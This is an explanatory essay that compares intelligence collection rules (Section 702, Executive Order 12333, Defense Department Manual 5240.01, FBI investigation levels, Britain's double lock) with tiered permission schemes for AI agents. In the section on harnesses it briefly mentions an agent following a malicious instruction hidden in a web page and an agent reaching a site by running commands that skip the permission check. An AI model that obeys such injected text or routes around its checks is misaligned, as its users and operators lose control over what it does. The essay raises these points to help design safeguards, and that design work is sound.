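# Intelligence collection rules as a model for AI agent permissions

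## Why intelligence agencies grade collection, and what AI agents collect

Intelligence collection rules are the laws, executive orders and internal procedures that govern how government agencies obtain information about people and what the agencies may do with it. The U.S. rules grade methods by how intrusive they are. An officer may read a newspaper more or less freely, but generally needs a court order to tap a telephone inside the country. Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, must similarly decide which actions an agent may take on its own and which need a person's approval.

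An analyst at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) might want to search for an American's name in messages the government collected under Section 702, a 2008 surveillance law for targeting foreigners abroad without individual warrants. (The law lapsed in June 2026, but existing court orders keep the program running for now.) Agencies may not use it to target a "U.S. person", broadly a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident, or certain U.S. groups and companies. But an American's messages with any of about 350,000 foreign targets still enter the database, as the House Intelligence Committee Democrats explain in *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*.

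The analyst's search is a query, meaning a search of information the government has already collected. The analyst must still write down specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence, and an FBI lawyer must approve it first, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). FBI searches of Americans' data rose about 35 percent in 2025, to 7,413, according to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

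Someone might ask an AI agent to find out about a new neighbor. The agent might search the web for the neighbor's name, open a few social media profiles, look up property and court records, and search the user's mailbox for earlier emails. It then writes a page on the neighbor's work, family and finances. The user does not have to give a reason, and usually no one else reviews the request.

No established literature specifically proposes modeling the agent's permission rules on the analyst's, so anyone assessing the idea has to combine what is known about intelligence collection rules and agent permissions. The comparison is imperfect. Much of the case for restraining the FBI rests on its power to arrest people, which a curious neighbor lacks. But the agent may draw on a dozen unrelated sources within minutes, while the analyst searches a database under a single set of procedures.

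### How the U.S. rules arose

Until the 1970s, American intelligence agencies largely decided for themselves whom to watch and how. The best-known result was COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a series of secret FBI operations that began in 1956 and aimed to disrupt domestic political groups, including the Communist Party, civil rights organizations and the Ku Klux Klan. It became public in 1971, after burglars took files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed copies to newspapers. Within the year, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover declared the centralized program over and said the bureau would handle later operations case by case. Nobody outside the bureau could enforce that promise.

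In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in The New York Times that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had run a large illegal operation against the domestic antiwar movement. According to Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019), the story helped lead to a Senate inquiry, which began the next month under Senator Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee interviewed 800 people, held 250 closed and 21 public hearings, and went through more than 100,000 documents, according to the Senate history *Church Committee Created*.

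The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) lists several abuses the committee found besides COINTELPRO. Under Project SHAMROCK, telecommunications companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of all telegrams entering or leaving the country, and the NSA passed them on to other agencies. Under HTLINGUAL, the CIA opened mail bound for the Soviet Union and China. Agencies also targeted civil rights leaders such as Martin Luther King Jr. The committee concluded in its final report that "many of the techniques used" in the FBI's COINTELPRO "would be intolerable in a democratic society."

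These cases involved different kinds of harm. Opening a letter is intrusive no matter who wrote it. SHAMROCK was objectionable mainly because of its scale and because telegrams collected by one agency reached others. In the King case, the problem was the choice of target. A rule about methods alone would have missed some of these harms, which helps explain why the later rules also cover who the target is and what an agency may keep, search and share.

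The introduction to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes the problem as how to maintain people's liberties while the government tries to protect their security. Two later measures still form the core of the answer. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) took the decision to wiretap away from the agency that wanted the wiretap. The government generally has to persuade a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court), that it has probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in December 1981, covers a great deal of collection that the court never reviews. It permits agencies to collect information about U.S. persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and it requires them to use the least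 intrusive techniques feasible inside the United States or against U.S. persons abroad.

The order's language about the least intrusive technique makes sense only if methods are ranked by intrusiveness. In practice, grading lets an agency do routine work quickly and keeps the longest delays for the most intrusive methods. A single rule for every method would either require a court application to read a public website or let officers tap a telephone as easily as they read the website.

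Section 702 later loosened part of this arrangement. From 2008, the FISA Court could approve a program each year, including its procedures for choosing targets and handling their messages, instead of ruling on each foreign target. Congress let the law lapse on June 12, 2026, but the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance that March. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this approval remains valid despite the lapse. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target again.

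### Who checks a search today

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write the procedures that govern the FBI analyst's search and submit them to the FISA Court. The court reviews them each year against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It works mostly in secret. When it considers an application to surveil an individual, it hears only from the government, though it can appoint outside advisers on legal or technical questions.

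The FBI's own lawyers approve searches for information about Americans, and its internal auditors review them afterwards. The Justice Department's National Security Division also reviews the searches and must report every violation it finds to the FISA Court. The division represents the government before the same court, which is an awkward combination. Even so, its reviewers noticed around 2016 that improper FBI searches were increasing.

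Inspectors general review the system less often and less directly. For the 2025 audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General interviewed 26 people and collected a large volume of documents, but it relied on the National Security Division's legal determinations about individual searches instead of making its own. The division has no independent access to the FBI's search systems and works from logs that the bureau sends each week. The many layers of review therefore share a source of evidence, and a search that never reaches the logs could escape all of them. The inspector general found one filtering tool in the FBI's main system that generated searches the bureau had not tracked.

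Congress receives regular compliance reports, and it has usually given Section 702 an expiry date, which forces a debate at each renewal. The current debate is largely about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American. A federal district court held in February 2025 that it generally does, and the case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

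The remaining body is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that studies whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. Its public reports on Section 702 in 2014 and 2023 gave outsiders some of their best information about the program, and Congress later wrote several of the 2023 recommendations into law. The board has been much weaker since 2025, when President Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign, leaving a single Republican member (Nextgov/FCW, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Its staff published another report in April 2026, largely favorable to Section 702, which the Cato Institute (2026) argued was "not a PCLOB report in any meaningful sense". A district court had ruled the removals unlawful, but the dispute was still before an appeals court in November 2026, when James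 (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board.

The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the FBI's past violations. An oversight office has an interest in that conclusion, but the record supports it, since the 2016 problem came to light through outside review. Anyone who copies the model would therefore need to copy the oversight as well as the approval step.

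### How an agent works, and where the permission check sits

An information-gathering agent is an AI model that uses tools such as web search, mailboxes and databases to find things out over many steps. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, often called a harness, does everything else.

In the neighbor example, the harness first gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools with the inputs each one accepts. The model replies with a structured request, such as one to run the web search tool with the neighbor's name and town. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model may then request another step, such as opening a profile page. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

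The harness checks permissions after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. It compares the request with a set of rules, then allows the call, blocks it, or asks the user for approval. Because the check is ordinary software outside the model, it can work even when the model makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. However, it depends on every route to the data going through the check. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer may be able to reach a website without using the web tool.

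Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells mainly to programmers, has a standard mode in which it reads files in the user's project without asking, but asks for approval before it edits a file or runs most commands. Users can write rules that allow a tool, block it, or require approval each time. They can also write rules for particular websites. A rule that blocks an action overrides one that allows it.

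This default makes sense for programming, where the main danger is that the agent deletes or breaks something. It works less well for the neighbor example, because finding out about a person consists almost entirely of reading, and a scheme that treats reading as harmless gives nearly every step the same grade. Intelligence rules focus instead on the gathering of information, so a wiretap is among the most tightly controlled methods even though it changes nothing on the target's telephone.

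A simple permission check also has less information than an FBI lawyer, who receives a written reason for the search. The check receives only a tool's name and inputs, which don't show why the user wants the information or what the agent has already found.

The intelligence vocabulary carries over to some extent. Collection means obtaining information for intelligence use, though when it legally begins depends on the rule book. When the agent searches the web for the neighbor, it obtains information the user did not have, which resembles collection. A search of the user's own mailbox looks more like a query, since the information is already in hand. The FBI's history shows that queries need rules too.

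### Permission tiers and capability tiers

A permission tier is a class of actions that an agent may take under the same approval and recording rules. Searching the open web might belong to one tier and searching a mailbox to another. A capability tier is a class of models grouped by what they are able to do, regardless of what they are permitted to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set thresholds called "High" and "Critical" for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Switching off a model's web access changes its permissions but not its capability tier.

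The two are easy to confuse because both produce numbered levels and because there is a good reason to link them. Suppose two models can use the same web search tool. The weaker one returns a list of pages that mention the neighbor. The stronger one attributes anonymous posts on a health forum to the neighbor because the poster's home town, job and turns of phrase match. Both searched public pages, but the second search revealed far more. A developer could reasonably require approval before the stronger model searches for a named person and let the weaker one proceed without it.

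A weaker model, however, is more likely to confuse two people with the same name and attach a stranger's criminal record to the neighbor. Greater capability can therefore reduce one harm while increasing another, and a developer would need to decide which harm a given tier is meant to control. FBI employees must complete training every year to keep their access to Section 702 data, which makes competence a condition of access. That practice offers only limited help here, because an AI model's competence is also part of the reason for caution.

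### Whose interests a permission protects

At least three parties have a stake in what the agent does. The user wants a useful answer, and doesn't want the agent to leak private files or spend money without asking. The operator, the business that offers the agent to users, wants to avoid legal trouble and damage to its own systems. The neighbor may want no search at all, or at least one that leaves out old court cases and relatives' addresses.

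Approval prompts mostly serve the user, who requested the information and so has little reason to refuse. It is as if an FBI analyst approved their own search. A prompt can still stop an agent from going further than the user intended, but it gives the neighbor almost no protection against a user who intends the intrusion. An operator could set limits to protect the neighbor, but it would be restricting its own paying customers.

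The person in the FBI's database is usually absent as well, and rarely learns of the search. One exception is that when the FBI searches Section 702 data for a member of Congress, it has to notify that member and the congressional leadership. Lawyers, auditors and judges partly represent the person being searched for, since they can rule on a search without wanting its results. U.S. rules give a foreigner abroad much less of this protection than an American. An agent's developer would have to decide whom to protect, and nationality would be a strange basis for a product that people use to look up their neighbors.

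## The written rules: approval, retention, sharing and audit

Defense Department Manual 5240.01 governs how the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, handle information about U.S. persons. It contains the procedures that Executive Order 12333 requires the Attorney General to approve. The manual came out in August 2016 and replaced the main chapters of a 1982 regulation, *DoD 5240.1-R*, but kept much of its wording.

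The department began calling itself the Department of War in 2025. Its online list of current manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries from as late as July 2026 and shows no amendment to 5240.01. A newer annex on signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals) dates from January 2021.

### Choosing a method

An officer needs a reason to collect information before choosing how to collect it. Under the 1982 regulation, information that identifies a U.S. person must be necessary to one of the agency's assigned functions and must fit one of 13 categories. These include foreign intelligence, threats to someone's safety, information the person has agreed to give, and publicly available information. A newspaper article automatically fits the last category, so it only has to meet the necessity test.

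The 2016 manual keeps both tests. It also forbids agencies to collect information solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and worship. Agencies may collect no more nonpublic information than the mission reasonably requires, according to the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016).

The 1982 regulation turns the executive order's "least intrusive means" rule into four steps. Suppose a Navy intelligence officer wants to know whether an American engineer is passing submarine designs to a foreign government. The officer starts with published sources or with the engineer's consent. If those are not feasible or don't yield enough, the officer may turn to cooperating sources, meaning people and organizations that knowingly and voluntarily provide information. Next, the officer may use other lawful techniques that need neither a warrant nor the Attorney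 General's approval, such as following the engineer. The officer may seek approval for a wiretap or a search of the engineer's home only when those techniques fall short.

This order follows how much legal process each method needs, which only roughly matches how much the method reveals. The 1982 definition of cooperating sources includes employers, universities, credit agencies and foreign governments. A credit file can therefore show years of debts and addresses and still rank as less intrusive than watching the same person from a parked car for an afternoon. The officer decides what is feasible or sufficient, and the 1982 passage that sets out the four steps does not require a written record that the less intrusive method failed.

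Inside the United States, the 1982 regulation also requires an agency to normally collect foreign intelligence about U.S. persons overtly, so that the source knows the information is going to the Defense Department. The agency may collect covertly only if the intelligence is significant, it cannot reasonably get the intelligence openly, and it is not trying to learn about anyone's domestic activities. It must also coordinate with the FBI and get written approval from the agency's head or a single designee. The rule treats deception separately from intrusion, so an undercover officer who asks a dinner guest one harmless question still needs approval, even though the question intrudes very little.

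The manual then has separate procedures for six kinds of technique:

- electronic surveillance, such as wiretaps;
- concealed monitoring, which means aiming hidden cameras or similar devices at people in places where they have no reasonable expectation of privacy;
- physical searches;
- searches of mail, and recording what is written on the outside of envelopes;
- physical surveillance, such as following someone;
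- undisclosed participation, which means joining an organization without revealing the link to an intelligence agency.

A senior official inside the intelligence agency can generally approve concealed monitoring, but searching someone's home without consent requires a court's approval. The procedure depends largely on whether the person could reasonably expect privacy, so two identical hidden cameras can fall under different procedures if an officer puts them in different places.

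The table below draws on the 1982 regulation and on FISA, the surveillance statute.

| Method | Facts required | Who approves | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources or the person's consent | The information is necessary to an assigned function and fits a permitted category | No special approval | None for the method |
| Employers, credit agencies and other cooperating sources | As above, and public sources or consent were not feasible or sufficient | No special approval | None for the method |
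| Covert collection of foreign intelligence about a U.S. person inside the country | Significant intelligence that the agency cannot reasonably get openly | Head of the agency or a single designee, in writing, after coordination with the FBI | None stated |
| Wiretap or home search inside the country | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | FISA Court, on an application the Attorney General has approved | Generally 90 days for a U.S. person, renewable |
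| Electronic surveillance of a U.S. person abroad (1982 rule) | Probable cause, significant intelligence, and no less intrusive technique that would reasonably work | Attorney General | 90 days |

In 2008, Congress moved the decision about Americans abroad from the Attorney General to the FISA Court. The requirement for court approval is in the same part of the statute as Section 702, so its future is tied to the same renewal debate.

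Requests to use the most intrusive techniques require detailed justification. Under the 1982 rules for surveillance abroad, the agency had to identify the target and give facts showing probable cause that the target fell into one of five classes, such as spies or officers of a foreign power. A person whose activities merely happened to benefit a foreign power did not qualify. The agency also had to describe the intelligence it expected to obtain, the technique it would use, and why less intrusive techniques would not work. If the technique required a physical trespass, the agency had to show that it involved no more intrusion than necessary.

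The request also had to explain who would receive the results and what would happen to the communications of Americans the agency overheard by accident. The Attorney General therefore approved both the wiretap and the plan for handling the information it collected. If the Attorney General had ruled only on the wiretap, the people who wanted the results would have decided who received them and how they were handled.

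### The FBI's three levels of investigation

The Defense Department's four steps rank methods, and the FBI also ranks investigations by how much reason there is to suspect someone. An investigator needs a predicate, the facts required before opening a given kind of investigation or using a given method. In *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, the Department of Justice draws the main distinction between assessments and predicated investigations, which are either preliminary or full. Agents work from a much longer internal handbook, the FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* (2016), which lists the methods available at each level.

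| Level | Predicate | Methods | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorized purpose and a clear objective, but no particular facts that suggest wrongdoing | Public and government records, interviews, informants, watching people in public | No fixed end, but supervisors review it periodically |
| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that a federal crime or national security threat may exist | Most lawful methods, including searches of discarded trash, but no search warrants or court-ordered wiretaps | Six months, with extensions |
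| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat | All lawful methods, including searches and wiretaps that a court has approved | No fixed end |

Suppose an agent hears a vague rumor that a shopkeeper is dangerous. The agent can open an assessment, look the shopkeeper up, talk to neighbors and watch the shop, but cannot use a wiretap, however useful it might be. If a customer then reports that the shopkeeper talked about buying explosives, the agent has an allegation and can open a preliminary investigation. Receipts for the explosives might support a full investigation. Even then, the agent can only apply for a wiretap, and a judge will separately require probable cause.

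The same method can therefore be acceptable or forbidden depending on what the agent already knows. A ranking of methods alone would give an agent with a rumor the same options as an agent with documentary evidence, and only the judge would be left to distinguish between them.

The FBI opened about 127,000 assessments from 2018 to 2024, or roughly 18,000 a year, according to *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Advocates quoted in The Intercept's *Based on a Vague Tip the Feds Can Surveil Anyone* (2017) argue that the threshold for opening one is too low and lets the bureau gather and keep a great deal of information even when nothing turns up. The FBI responds that assessments are a sensible way to handle tips quickly, that they are subject to oversight, and that agents usually close them soon if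 they find too little for a fuller investigation.

Someone has to check tips before there is evidence, so an assessment can't require evidence first. But informants and physical surveillance are fairly serious methods to use on a person whom no facts connect to wrongdoing. Since an assessment needs almost no predicate, the person's protection comes from the limits on methods and on what the bureau keeps afterwards.

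The rules also depend on the kind of target. The FBI applies extra review to a "sensitive investigative matter", such as one involving a politician, a religious group or a journalist. An assessment of a pastor can need legal review and a senior manager's approval even if the agent plans only to read public records. The extra review responds to the problem in the Martin Luther King case.

Suspicion does not always work well as a threshold for intelligence work. The FBI can open a full investigation to collect foreign intelligence that policymakers have requested, without suspecting anyone of a crime. Under the bureau's handbook, agents in these cases cannot use some methods that are allowed in other full investigations. Separate approval rules cover FBI searches of Section 702 data.

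### The British double lock

Britain requires two people in different branches of government to agree before its agencies use the most intrusive methods. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covers intercepting messages, hacking devices (called "equipment interference"), and keeping large sets of personal data.

When an intelligence service seeks a warrant, a Secretary of State, who is a senior government minister, decides first. The minister must conclude that the warrant is necessary and that the intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve. The minister must also be satisfied with the arrangements for protecting the material and limiting its disclosure. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the conclusions on necessity and proportionality. Unless the case is urgent, the warrant cannot take effect until the commissioner approves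 it. *The double lock*, by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees this system, calls it a two-stage approval.

Bulk warrants, which let an agency gather communications on a large scale, have additional controls, described in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The minister must decide on each warrant personally, and the agencies may rely only on purposes from a list the minister has approved. A parliamentary committee receives the list every three months, and the Prime Minister reviews it at least once a year.

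The value of the judge's approval depends on how closely the judge reviews the minister's decision. The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review, the process by which British courts examine government decisions. Traditionally, judicial review considers whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the judge would have made the same choice. Critics worried that this would make approval close to automatic. The Act partly addresses this concern by requiring commissioners to take enough care to meet its general duties on privacy, but this standard still gives the minister's view more weight than it would have if commissioners decided each case afresh.

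American practice also has two stages. The Attorney General approves a FISA application, and the FISA Court then decides for itself whether the government has shown probable cause. In the British system, the judge mainly reviews a decision that an elected politician has already made and must answer for in Parliament. This makes it clearer who is to blame for a bad warrant, but the minister may also feel pressure to approve a request to avoid being blamed for an attack.

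A 2024 amendment created a simpler approval process for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A commissioner must still normally approve an authorization for one of these datasets, but can also approve a category of datasets in advance. An agency can then add another dataset of that type without a new judicial decision. This saves time, but if someone reads the category too broadly, no judge will see the dataset that should have fallen outside it.

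### Emergencies

All these systems let officials act before getting the usual approval when waiting would be dangerous. For example, the 1982 Defense Department regulation let an official authorize emergency surveillance of a U.S. person abroad if delay would lose significant intelligence and substantially harm national security, if someone's life or safety was in immediate danger, or if a defense installation or government property was in immediate danger.

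The few officials who could give this permission included the secretaries of the military departments, the head of the NSA, and any general or admiral at the overseas location who was responsible for the target or for the people at risk. The official had to notify the department's general counsel promptly, and the general counsel had to notify the Attorney General as soon as possible. The surveillance had to stop when the Attorney General made a decision or after 72 hours, whichever came first.

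Normally the authorizing official still had to find probable cause that the target was, for instance, a spy or an agent of a foreign power. The regulation dropped that requirement when a life was in danger. The exception makes sense in a kidnapping, where the most useful telephone to trace may belong to the hostage. A rule that allowed intrusive methods only against suspects would block surveillance that the hostage would want.

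Under FISA, the Attorney General can authorize emergency surveillance inside the United States, but must apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it obtained as evidence. In the UK, a minister can likewise issue an urgent warrant without prior judicial approval. A Judicial Commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve it, and a refusal cancels the warrant. The commissioner can also order the agency to destroy the material it collected under the warrant.

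The time limits make an emergency approval expire unless someone acts to continue it. If the approval lasted until somebody objected, ending it would depend on reviewers who might not know about the surveillance. But later review cannot fully undo an intrusion, because destroying a recording does not make the officer who heard it forget what was on it.

The 1982 regulation was much stricter about ordinary departures from its rules. An agency had to request an exception in writing, and the Secretary of Defense had to approve it personally, with the Attorney General's agreement where the law required it.

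### When information counts as "collected"

Most of the rules on keeping and sharing information begin to apply when an agency has "collected" it. Under the 1982 regulation, information was collected only when an employee had received it for use in the course of official duties. If a source volunteered papers, the agency collected them when an employee officially accepted them for use. Data that an agency acquired electronically counted as collected only after someone had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore hold large numbers of unprocessed recordings of Americans without having "collected" any of them under the regulation.

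The 2016 manual moved the starting point to when an agency receives information. According to the Department of Defense's fact sheet, this means all the manual's protections apply immediately, and it matches how agencies treat other federal records.

The 1982 regulation gave an agency 90 days to decide whether it could permanently keep information about a U.S. person, starting only when someone accepted or processed the material. The 2016 manual starts the count earlier, when the material arrives, but usually allows five years and in some cases 25.

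Suppose a box of papers arrives in January 2018, the five-year limit applies, and nobody opens the box until January 2024. Under the old definition, the papers would count as collected in 2024, and the agency would have until about April of that year to decide what to keep. Under the new one, it would have had to destroy any unevaluated information about Americans by January 2023, before anyone opened the box. But if an officer had opened the box and accepted the papers on the day they arrived, the agency would have had to decide by April 2018 under the old rule, while the new rule would still have given it until January 2023.

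The 2016 change therefore protects people best when the agency leaves collected data unexamined, and it is more permissive about material that the agency examines promptly. The department attributes the longer retention periods to their earlier start. That explains part of the increase, but the department acknowledges that it also considered the practical benefits of keeping data longer. The manual makes an exception for material that nobody can yet read, such as an encrypted file. The retention period for that material starts only when the agency makes it intelligible, which preserves part of the 1982 approach.

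Under another exception, an employee who views a web page without copying, saving or using it has not collected the information. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025) calls this "research" and uses "collection" only once someone copies, saves, adds to or uses what they found. An Army analyst could read a person's public posts as research, then begin collecting by taking a screenshot.

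That boundary is reasonably clear for a person at a screen but harder to apply to an AI agent. An agent reads a page by having its text copied into the model's input, and a log often keeps the text afterwards. If copying counts as collection, the agent collects everything it reads. If collection instead requires a deliberate decision to save or use the material, a developer has to specify which step in the software counts as that decision.

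### From receipt to deletion

The limits that apply after this point are part of what intelligence lawyers call minimization, the rules that restrict acquiring, keeping and sharing information about protected people. To see how these limits work together, suppose a Defense Department officer abroad secretly photographs a foreign arms dealer's customer ledger. One of its several hundred entries lists the name and telephone number of a machinist in Ohio, along with three payments.

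The agency collected the entry when it received it, even though it was targeting only the dealer. The manual calls this incidental collection. The agency must evaluate the entry promptly, and may keep it unevaluated for at most 25 years because the dealer was outside the United States. If the target had been a person or place inside the country, the limit would have been five years. The machinist's privacy interest is the same in both cases. The longer limit probably reflects the expectation that collection abroad will contain fewer Americans, but it gives this machinist less protection.

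The protections also depend on someone recognizing that the machinist is a U.S. person. The 1982 regulation presumed that a person outside the country was not a U.S. person unless the agency had specific information to the contrary. An Ohio telephone number makes this case easy, but the agency could treat an American living in Cairo and using a local number as a foreigner.

An analyst evaluating the entry has to decide whether the agency may keep it permanently. The 1982 regulation lists several grounds for keeping information that an agency picked up incidentally, including that the agency could have collected it deliberately, that it is necessary to understand foreign intelligence, or that it may point to a crime. Payments for machine-gun parts would probably qualify. If the machinist had bought only a hunting trip from the dealer's legitimate business, the agency would probably have to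 remove the entry. The 2016 manual has the agency make this decision at the most specific level practicable, so it should be able to remove the machinist from the ledger and keep the rest.

Other analysts might find the entry while it is in the database. The 1982 regulation limited access to people with a need to know. The 2016 manual adds that analysts must design searches to avoid returning irrelevant information about Americans as far as practicable, and that agencies must have written procedures for recording why someone searched unevaluated material for a U.S. person. The old regulation defined "retention" as keeping information that someone could retrieve by a person's name or other identifying data, which excluded names in unindexed paper files. Text search now makes nearly every name retrievable, so the rules on searches matter more than they would have in 1982.

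The manual sets additional rules for collections such as a hospital database containing 100,000 American patients, as opposed to a ledger with one American in it. It calls these collections "special circumstances" and identifies them by the volume of information about U.S. persons, the proportion of the collection that information makes up, its sensitivity, and the intrusiveness of the method. A senior intelligence official must make specific decisions about the value of the collection and consider extra safeguards. For these collections, the five-year limit applies even if the agency was targeting someone abroad.

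The possible safeguards include restricting access to a few people, requiring approval for each search, and masking records so that an analyst can see that information about an American exists but cannot read it without further permission. Of the manual's rules, these most directly address the kind of harm that Project SHAMROCK caused, because they apply to large collections even when every item is ordinary. However, the manual does not specify how many records trigger the rules, so an official who underestimates what a database contains may never apply them.

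If the analyst keeps the machinist's entry, other agencies may want to know about it. A report on the dealer would normally replace the machinist's name with "a U.S. person", provided the report still made sense. Officials call this masking too, though it applies to a finished report instead of a database record. A reader who needs the name can ask for it and explain why. If the report is meant to show that this particular machinist is supplying weapons parts, the analyst can include the name from the start.

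The 1982 regulation allows an agency to share identifying information only with a recipient it reasonably believes needs the information for a lawful government function. Permitted recipients are Defense Department employees and contractors, law enforcement agencies, other intelligence agencies, other authorized federal agencies, and foreign governments covered by an agreement. Sharing with anyone else requires approval from the agency's lawyers, who must first consult the Justice Department and the Pentagon's general counsel.

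One provision weakens this considerably by letting an agency send information, except signals intelligence, to another intelligence agency without first judging whether it is relevant. The recipient decides that, because the sender may not know what the recipient is working on. As a result, the machinist's name can reach several agencies before anyone has concluded that it matters. The 2016 manual adds requirements for sharing unevaluated information and for analyzing the case before sharing with foreign governments.

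At the end of the evaluation period, the agency must delete the entry from its intelligence databases unless it has decided that the entry meets the standard for permanent retention. A high-level official can extend the period, but only with a written finding that the extension is necessary and that the information is likely to be valuable. The default is therefore deletion, at least on paper. But deletion by one agency does not remove copies held by another, so information shared early can remain in use after the first agency decides it was not worth keeping.

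### Audits and the duty to report

A deletion rule is of little use if nobody checks the database. The 2016 manual calls for agencies to audit access to systems that hold information about U.S. persons and to review queries periodically. A separate 2017 directive covers wider oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Intel Oversight* explains that an oversight official must review any allegation that an intelligence activity was illegal or improper, and that reports go to higher authorities every quarter. Agency heads may not punish employees or contractors for reporting activity they reasonably believe is questionable.

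The duty to report is broad. A 2024 handbook from the Inspector General of the Marine Corps defines a "questionable intelligence activity" as one that someone has reason to believe may be unlawful or may violate an executive order or an applicable policy. The person reporting it need not prove a violation. The handbook also defines "significant or highly sensitive matters", which can include lawful activities. The 2017 directive uses a similar category for matters that could raise questions about whether intelligence work is proper. An operation that followed every rule but would horrify the public could therefore still be reported to senior officials.

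The department also inspects its own agencies. GAO's *DOD Intelligence* (2024) reports that these inspections produced more than 100 findings and recommendations about oversight programs over five years. That number is hard to interpret because it depends on how thoroughly the inspectors looked as well as how well the agencies complied. GAO also identified risks to the oversight office's future success. The Federation of American Scientists observed that outsiders struggle to judge how well the internal system works because most of what it examines is classified.

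GAO found that the FBI undercounts violations of its assessment policy because it relies on self-reporting and infrequent audits. Agents may not realize that an assessment broke the rules, and those who do have a reason not to report it. The FBI opens about 18,000 assessments a year, so occasional audits will miss most of the violations that agents don't report. The rules can require supervisors to review each assessment on a schedule, but someone outside the investigation has to check often enough to know whether they do.

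## The theoretical case: a tiered permission scheme for an AI agent

Technology companies and governments already grade what software may do on a person's behalf. Most of their schemes measure the danger to the user's data or the operator's systems, and few cover the danger to people the agent looks up.

### What existing systems grade

To read a Google Calendar, an app needs the account's owner to grant it a "scope", which is permission to use one kind of data in one way. According to Google's *Sensitive scope verification*, the review an app needs depends on the kind of data and whether the app will only read it or also change it. The developer must explain in writing why the app needs each sensitive scope and why a narrower one would not be enough.

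Google's requirement that developers explain in writing why their app needs access resembles the least intrusive means rule. It is stricter in one respect than the 1982 Defense Department version, which required no such explanation. However, the developer explains the need once for the whole app, while an FBI analyst must justify each search. Google says its review is meant to protect user data. The user here is the account's owner, and the people who wrote the emails in the mailbox have no part in the decision.

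Claude Code now starts most sessions in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the reviewing model by default blocks mass deletion of cloud files, changes to shared systems, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. It allows read-only web requests. An agent could normally open 40 public pages about one person without being blocked, because it would change, delete and leak nothing.

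One of Anthropic's default rules comes closer to protecting outsiders. It stops the agent from putting live personal data, such as an email address from a database, into the description of a proposed code change unless the user has named those details and the recipient. But the rule limits only sharing, so the agent may still find the address.

Researchers have built tiered schemes too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes five tiers for coding agents, the lowest of which is for agents that can only read. *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for personal agents, has two tiers. The agent may use its internal tools freely but needs the user's consent for each call to an outside tool. The internal tools include the agent's memory, so an agent that looked up a neighbor last month could search its notes on the neighbor today without asking the user. The FBI's rules require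 a separate justification for that kind of search.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 permission systems that let individual users set the rules. Six did not define the threat they were meant to stop. Of the other 15, 12 tried to keep all of the agent's actions in line with its task, and three tried only to prevent leaks of sensitive data. Nearly all of them treated a faulty or manipulated agent as the danger, and only one considered malicious users. Almost none of these designs address a user who deliberately investigates a neighbor, because the agent is doing what the user wants.

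*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity system in China, does consider third parties harmed by an agent. The system would help them trace whoever is responsible after the harm, but it wouldn't limit the agent's search.

The most detailed government advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The agencies recommend grading an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily they can be reversed. They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to prevent those agents from moving themselves into riskier work.

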